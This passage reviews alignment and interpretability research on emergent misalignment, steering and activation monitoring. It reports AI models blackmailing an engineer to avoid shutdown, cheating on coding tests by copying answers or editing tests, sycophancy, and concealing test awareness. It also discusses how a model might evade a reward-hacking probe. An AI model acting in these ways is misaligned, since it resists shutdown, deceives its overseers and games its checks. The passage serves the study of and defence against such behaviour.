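If what a model learns in training spreads through concepts it already has, its representations before training should help predict which answers will go wrong. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded how two Qwen models with 32 billion weights represented hundreds of test questions before the harmful fine-tuning. They then used a linear model to predict from these representations how harmless the answers would be after fine-tuning. The predictions explained 20 to 50% of the variation between questions.

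Developers can't yet use the method to get a warning before fine-tuning, because the linear model must first be fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on some of the questions before it can predict the scores on others. Part of its success may also come from recognising subjects on which any model is more likely to give a harmful answer.

Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning shifted the representations of training and test questions in similar directions. At the last token of each question, the more a test question's original representation resembled those of the training questions, the more its shift resembled theirs. We would expect this if training changes shared concepts, but we would also expect it if gradients overlapped without any concept of character.

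The results from one of their datasets are hard to explain by character alone. They trained models on either the most popular or the least popular answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The unpopular answers caused more misalignment, but the popular ones also caused some. Nothing about a popular chemistry answer suggests a bad character, so in this case the new training may simply have undone some of the model's earlier training.

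### Training that stays too narrow

Developers often have the opposite problem, because good behaviour learned in one setting may not appear in others. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that several companies' models, including Claude Sonnet 4, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe their attempts to fix this.

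Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to act unethically, in scenarios similar to the tests, reduced its misbehaviour rate across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on scenarios like these did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations.

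A different dataset worked better. It contains conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. The AI is not in a dilemma itself, so the examples look quite unlike the tests. Yet training on them reduced misbehaviour as much as training on the largest set of test-like cases, using one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model did better in a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

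In another experiment, training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few if any of these texts concerned blackmail. The improvement persisted through further training with reinforcement learning. Training on harmful requests also worked better when the researchers added descriptions of software tools the model didn't need, apparently because this made the examples more varied.

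Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because training had mostly taught Claude to behave well in conversations, so when it met a dramatic story about an AI, it fell back on what it had learned from text about how fictional AIs behave. In support of this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training had tied some of its good behaviour to the concept "Claude" rather than the broader concept of an AI assistant. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, answered questions about values differently when they were worded with "Claude" instead of "you".

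Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But training against a specific failure can generalize. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations.

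### Why some lessons spread

Whether training changes other behaviour probably depends partly on whether a narrow rule explains the examples as well as a broad trait does. A thousand refusals in nearly identical traps fit the rule "decline in situations like this", and a model can learn that rule without changing its other behaviour. No rule that simple explains thoughtful advice on many kinds of dilemma, so a concept of good character predicts the advice better. Training on bad advice seems to have broad effects because models already associate such advice with a type of person. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that models learn general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one subject. When they varied the learning rate during training, they did not find a solution that learned the narrow lesson equally well with clearly less broad misbehaviour.

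If this is right, changing the explanation should change the spread even when the examples stay the same. The security-course version of the insecure code is one case. In another, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing different intended values, then gave them identical alignment training. The models adopted different values.

However, this account is easy to fit to results after the fact. The reasoning in the better test-like examples should also have pointed to a broad character, but those examples improved results on the wider audit less than the advice did. Variety may matter separately from the reasons given.

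The two outcomes also look more different than they are because researchers count different things. In studies of emergent misalignment, the rate of misaligned answers starts close to zero, so if narrow training makes 6% of unrelated answers misaligned, its effect seems to have spread remarkably far. In alignment training, researchers count the failures that remain, so if training removed only 6% of them, its effect would seem not to have spread at all.

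A fairer comparison would train two copies of one model, one on good versions of a set of examples and the other on bad versions, test both on the same questions, and measure how far each kind of training shifts the model's activity within the persona subspace. If training changes behaviour through broad concepts, the advice about dilemmas should shift that activity much further than the test-like refusals do. Kutasov and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results don't show whether it does.

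## Whether one concept can be adjusted without disturbing others

Changing a single weight in the bred skull network could move the mouth without affecting the rest of the picture. In language models, researchers usually adjust a concept by steering, which doesn't change the weights. Steering tests separability more directly than fine-tuning does, because the researchers choose which direction to steer in.

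### Adding and removing a direction

The simplest direction to steer with is the difference between the model's average representation h of texts with the concept and of texts without it:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

Researchers usually rescale v to length 1. To strengthen the concept, they add a multiple of v at every token:

h′ = h + α · v

A negative α weakens the concept. To remove it, they project it out, which means subtracting whatever the representation has along v:

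h′ = h − (v · h) · v

For example, if v is (1, 0) and h is (3, 2), adding αv with α = 2 gives (5, 2), and projecting out v gives (0, 2). With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can also fix a latent's activation at a chosen value c. If its current activation is f, this adds (c − f) times the latent's direction to h.

The texts without the concept determine how fine the direction is. If researchers compare texts about golden retrievers with random texts, the difference includes everything that sets animals and dogs apart from other subjects. If they compare them with texts about Labradors, the shared part cancels:

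(dog + golden) − (dog + Labrador) = golden − Labrador

The first direction would make a model write more about dogs in general, and the second should mainly change the breed.

### Two concepts at 60 degrees

Suppose the direction for "golden retriever" is (1, 0) and the direction for "Labrador" is (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees apart. As before, the reading of a concept is the dot product of the representation and the concept's direction. Moving a representation by 1 along the "golden retriever" direction raises the golden retriever reading by 1, but it also raises the Labrador reading by 0.5, the cosine of 60 degrees. Projecting "golden retriever" out of a pure Labrador representation leaves (0, 0.87), which lowers the Labrador reading from 1 to 0.75.

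A push of (1, −0.58) raises the golden retriever reading by 1 and leaves the Labrador reading unchanged. It is 1.15 times as long as the simple push, by the same formula as for changing one of two overlapping outputs. Longer pushes are more likely to disturb something else.

However, the change of 0.5 may not affect the model's output. Later layers might read Labradors along (0, 1.15), which gives 1 for a pure Labrador and 0 for a pure golden retriever. In that case the simple push leaves the Labrador reading unchanged, while the corrected push lowers it by 0.67. Small readings could also have no effect on later layers. Researchers therefore cannot judge how precise an edit is from the angles between directions, and have to measure what happens to the output.

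### Measuring precision

A good test of precision measures four things:

- The effect on the target, such as how often the model writes about golden retrievers.
- The effect on related concepts, such as whether it can still describe Labradors correctly.
- The loss of general ability, such as following instructions and writing fluently.
- The effect of a random direction of the same length, as a control.

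All four depend on how strongly the concept is adjusted. A weak method can look precise because it changes little, so side effects can be compared fairly only when every method has the same effect on the target concept.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with other ways of getting a concept into a model's answers. They used 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. For each concept, they generated 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. They then steered the model while it answered 10 ordinary instructions.

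A language model gave each answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the result on the other half.

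They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in text. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
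| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe detected concepts as well as the difference of averages did, but steered less than half as well. The two-dimensional example suggests why. A probe learns the direction that best separates its examples, which may be one like (1, −0.58) that works by cancelling an overlapping concept. Adding that direction to a representation also removes some of the overlapping concept.

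With every method, stronger steering made the models worse at following instructions. In the earlier layers, it eventually also made the concept less prominent in the answers.

AxBench is better evidence of how strongly these methods work than of how narrowly they work. None of its three scores covers related concepts, so an answer that also brings in other dog breeds could get full marks for "golden retriever". The training examples without the concept also came from general instructions, which tends to produce coarse directions.

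Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the sparse autoencoders did badly partly because their latents had poor labels. The labels in AxBench were generated automatically, and often described single words and missed broader themes. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents to the tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, latents from the 9-billion-weight model steered about as well as LoRA on several sites, but not as well as prompting.

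This shows that some latents steer well, but not that a developer can find one for any given concept. They kept only the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts from a large list. Prompting also improved with the new labels, which suggests the concepts were easier.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, draw a different lesson from AxBench, arguing that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts nobody has thought of than for acting on concepts researchers can already name. Someone who wants to steer a model towards golden retrievers can collect examples, and a prompt works well because developers train models to follow instructions. They acknowledge that newer results with known concepts are more favourable to autoencoders. On their account, an autoencoder might be more useful for finding an unexpected side effect of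 steering than for the steering itself.

Simple steering has proved useful in safety testing. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when it was being tested. Simple steering against this awareness worked better than more complex methods. Prompting isn't an obvious substitute, since telling a model that it is not in a test may make it more suspicious.

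### Traits and emotions

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues used differences between average activations to find directions for character traits such as sycophancy, which they called persona vectors. They also steered models towards an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. This reduced how far training shifted the model towards the trait, presumably because the steering already supplied what the weights would otherwise have learned. It also damaged general ability less than steering against the trait afterwards.

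Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did something similar for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion. The researchers averaged its representations of each emotion's stories, then subtracted the average over all the emotions to remove what the stories had in common. They also projected out the main directions of variation in neutral texts, to remove influences unrelated to emotion.

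They then steered an early version of the model in the blackmail scenario, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test and didn't blackmail anyone. They also asked the model to write code that summed a list of numbers faster than the computer could, so it could pass the tests only by cheating. A steering strength of 0.05 means that the added vector is 5% as long as a typical representation.

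| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |

These effects are large for such small pushes, and they are strong evidence that the model uses the directions. The emotion vectors overlap, and they vary most along a direction that separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. But steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so how pleasant the emotion is does not alone explain the results.

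Steering towards "calm" stopped the blackmail and the cheating, but in other tests it made the model more sycophantic. Steering away from "calm", "happy" or "loving" reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. For example, without steering, the model politely disagreed with a user who believed that their paintings predicted the future. Steering towards "loving" made it encourage the belief, and steering away from "loving" made it disagree more bluntly.

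We would expect broad side effects like these even if the model represented "calm" separately from other concepts, because calmness affects many of a person's behaviours too. To change only one behaviour, such as blackmail, developers would need a direction for something narrower than an emotion, such as using a secret as a threat.

Measuring only one behavior can also miss a side effect. Strong steering away from "calm" often led the model to tell the whole company about the executive's affair, which does not count as blackmail because it makes no threat. Strong steering towards "angry" had a similar result, so the blackmail rate rose and then fell as the steering became stronger. Judged by the blackmail rate alone, that fall could have been mistaken for an improvement.

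### Adjusting single latents

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested narrower adjustments in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026). They fine-tuned four open models on bad medical, legal or security advice and found the latents whose activity had changed most compared with models trained on good advice. From these they chose 25 to 39 per model whose descriptions suggested a link to misbehaviour or safety. They then steered the well-behaved models with one latent at a time, adding a multiple of its direction at every token.

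The table shows the highest rate of misaligned answers they could reach without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

| Model | Latents tested | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest rate, one latent | Highest rate, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

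The fine-tuning rates are the highest in the detailed results for each subject. The paper's summary gives lower rates of 23% for Llama and 25% for Qwen.

As a control, the researchers steered three of the models with 50 random latents each, drawn from those whose activity had changed most. The best rate for a random latent averaged at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the chosen latents. The researchers tried extra strengths for promising latents, which slightly favours the chosen ones, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

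The latents also had distinct effects. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 the same question, one of its three strongest latents produced fantasies of being worshipped, another strict rules about how men and women should behave, and the third calls for mass action. This suggests that the model has several forms of bad character that can be adjusted separately, as well as whatever they share, such as the persona subspace. However, the researchers mainly checked for side effects by judging whether the answers were coherent, so the experiment did not show whether a latent for one kind of misbehaviour left the model's knowledge or other traits intact.

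Adjusting latents could also repair misaligned models. Strengthening one related to the assistant's role reduced Llama's misalignment rate after training on bad medical data from 23% to under 2%. But subtracting the latents that best caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it. A model may be able to produce the same behaviour in several ways, so adding a direction can be enough to cause the behaviour even if the model does not depend on that direction.

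Vetter and colleagues then looked for the kind of text that might have produced these latents. The training data of the four models is not public, so they ranked a million web documents from an open collection by how strongly each document activated each latent. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive control and sarcastic opinion pieces. The ranking is evidence of what the latents respond to, but it does not show that those documents created them.

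They also trained the models on the documents that most activated 23 of the latents. Activity rose in 21 of the 23, but the models mostly produced something like web text instead of coherent misaligned answers. Even after GPT-4o-mini tidied the documents into answers, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Training on newly written questions and answers about the same themes produced a rate of up to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for the same model when the themes came from random documents. Training can therefore increase the intended latent's activity but still change behaviour much less precisely than steering with that latent does.

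### Monitoring coarse and fine concepts

Developers can also monitor a direction without changing it, raising an alarm when the reading passes a threshold. Such a monitor raises many false alarms if the concept is coarse-grained and misses variants if the concept is fine-grained.

Suppose an AI agent does 100,000 programming tasks and cheats on 100 of them. In 40 cases it copies the expected answers into its code, and in the other 60 it cheats in some other way, such as editing the tests. One monitor watches for the coarse concept "taking a shortcut", and another for the fine concept "copying the expected answers". With invented but plausible error rates, the results might be:

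| Concept monitored | Cheating caught | Honest tasks flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a shortcut | 95 of 100 | 1,998 of 99,900 | 5% |
| Copying the expected answers | 38 of 100 | 10 of 99,900 | 79% |

The coarse monitor wrongly flags some honest tasks because most shortcuts in programming are legitimate. It does this for only 2% of honest tasks, but they are so common that nearly all its alarms are false. The fine monitor is usually right when it raises an alarm, but it misses most of the cheating. Developers could run many fine monitors, but these would only cover forms of cheating they have already thought of. They could also use the coarse monitor to choose which tasks get a slower, more careful check.

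The same two errors can show how broad or narrow a latent's concept is. Jørgensen and Hansen note that if a latent is active almost only on texts with a certain label, but misses many of them, it probably stands for a subcategory of the label. If it is active on nearly all of them but also on many other texts, it probably stands for something broader. Absorption makes it risky to use latents as monitors, because a latent for a broad concept may not activate on some of the concept's clearest cases.

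AxBench included a test closer to real monitoring, in which only about 1% of the texts contained the concept. The ranking of the methods barely changed, and sparse autoencoders still did poorly. But AxBench's harder test examples used related words in a different sense, so they did not directly test confusion between a concept and its subcategories.

Companies already build monitors of this kind. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a reward without doing the task as intended) and describes probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. Such a monitor works only while the signal and the cheating keep occurring together. If developers trained a model to avoid setting off the probe, the model might learn to cheat without producing the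 signal.

### Turning activity into text

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate representations into ordinary language, so they don't need to choose a concept in advance. They use two copies of the model under study. The first describes a representation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the representation from that description alone. They train both copies with reinforcement learning to make the rebuilt representation as close as possible to the original.

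During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but did not say so in its answer. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

The same tool can write "a dog" or "a freshly clipped golden retriever", so its descriptions have no fixed level of detail. But the training rewards rebuilding the representation accurately, so it favours whatever accounts for most of that representation. If the breed accounts for only a small part of the vector, leaving it out barely reduces accuracy. The training also doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions. The first copy might guess a plausible detail from the context, so a detailed description doesn't prove that the model represents the distinction it mentions.

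Another tool, the Jacobian lens, finds words for the concepts in a model's middle layers. It uses the average effect that small changes to a representation have on later processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar representations, calculates a separate average for each group and gives little weight to groups with poor results. In their preliminary tests, this version found the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

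These tools matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Anthropic's monitors for its deployed models are already based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey writes that these are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions more generally that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not yet understand their limits well.
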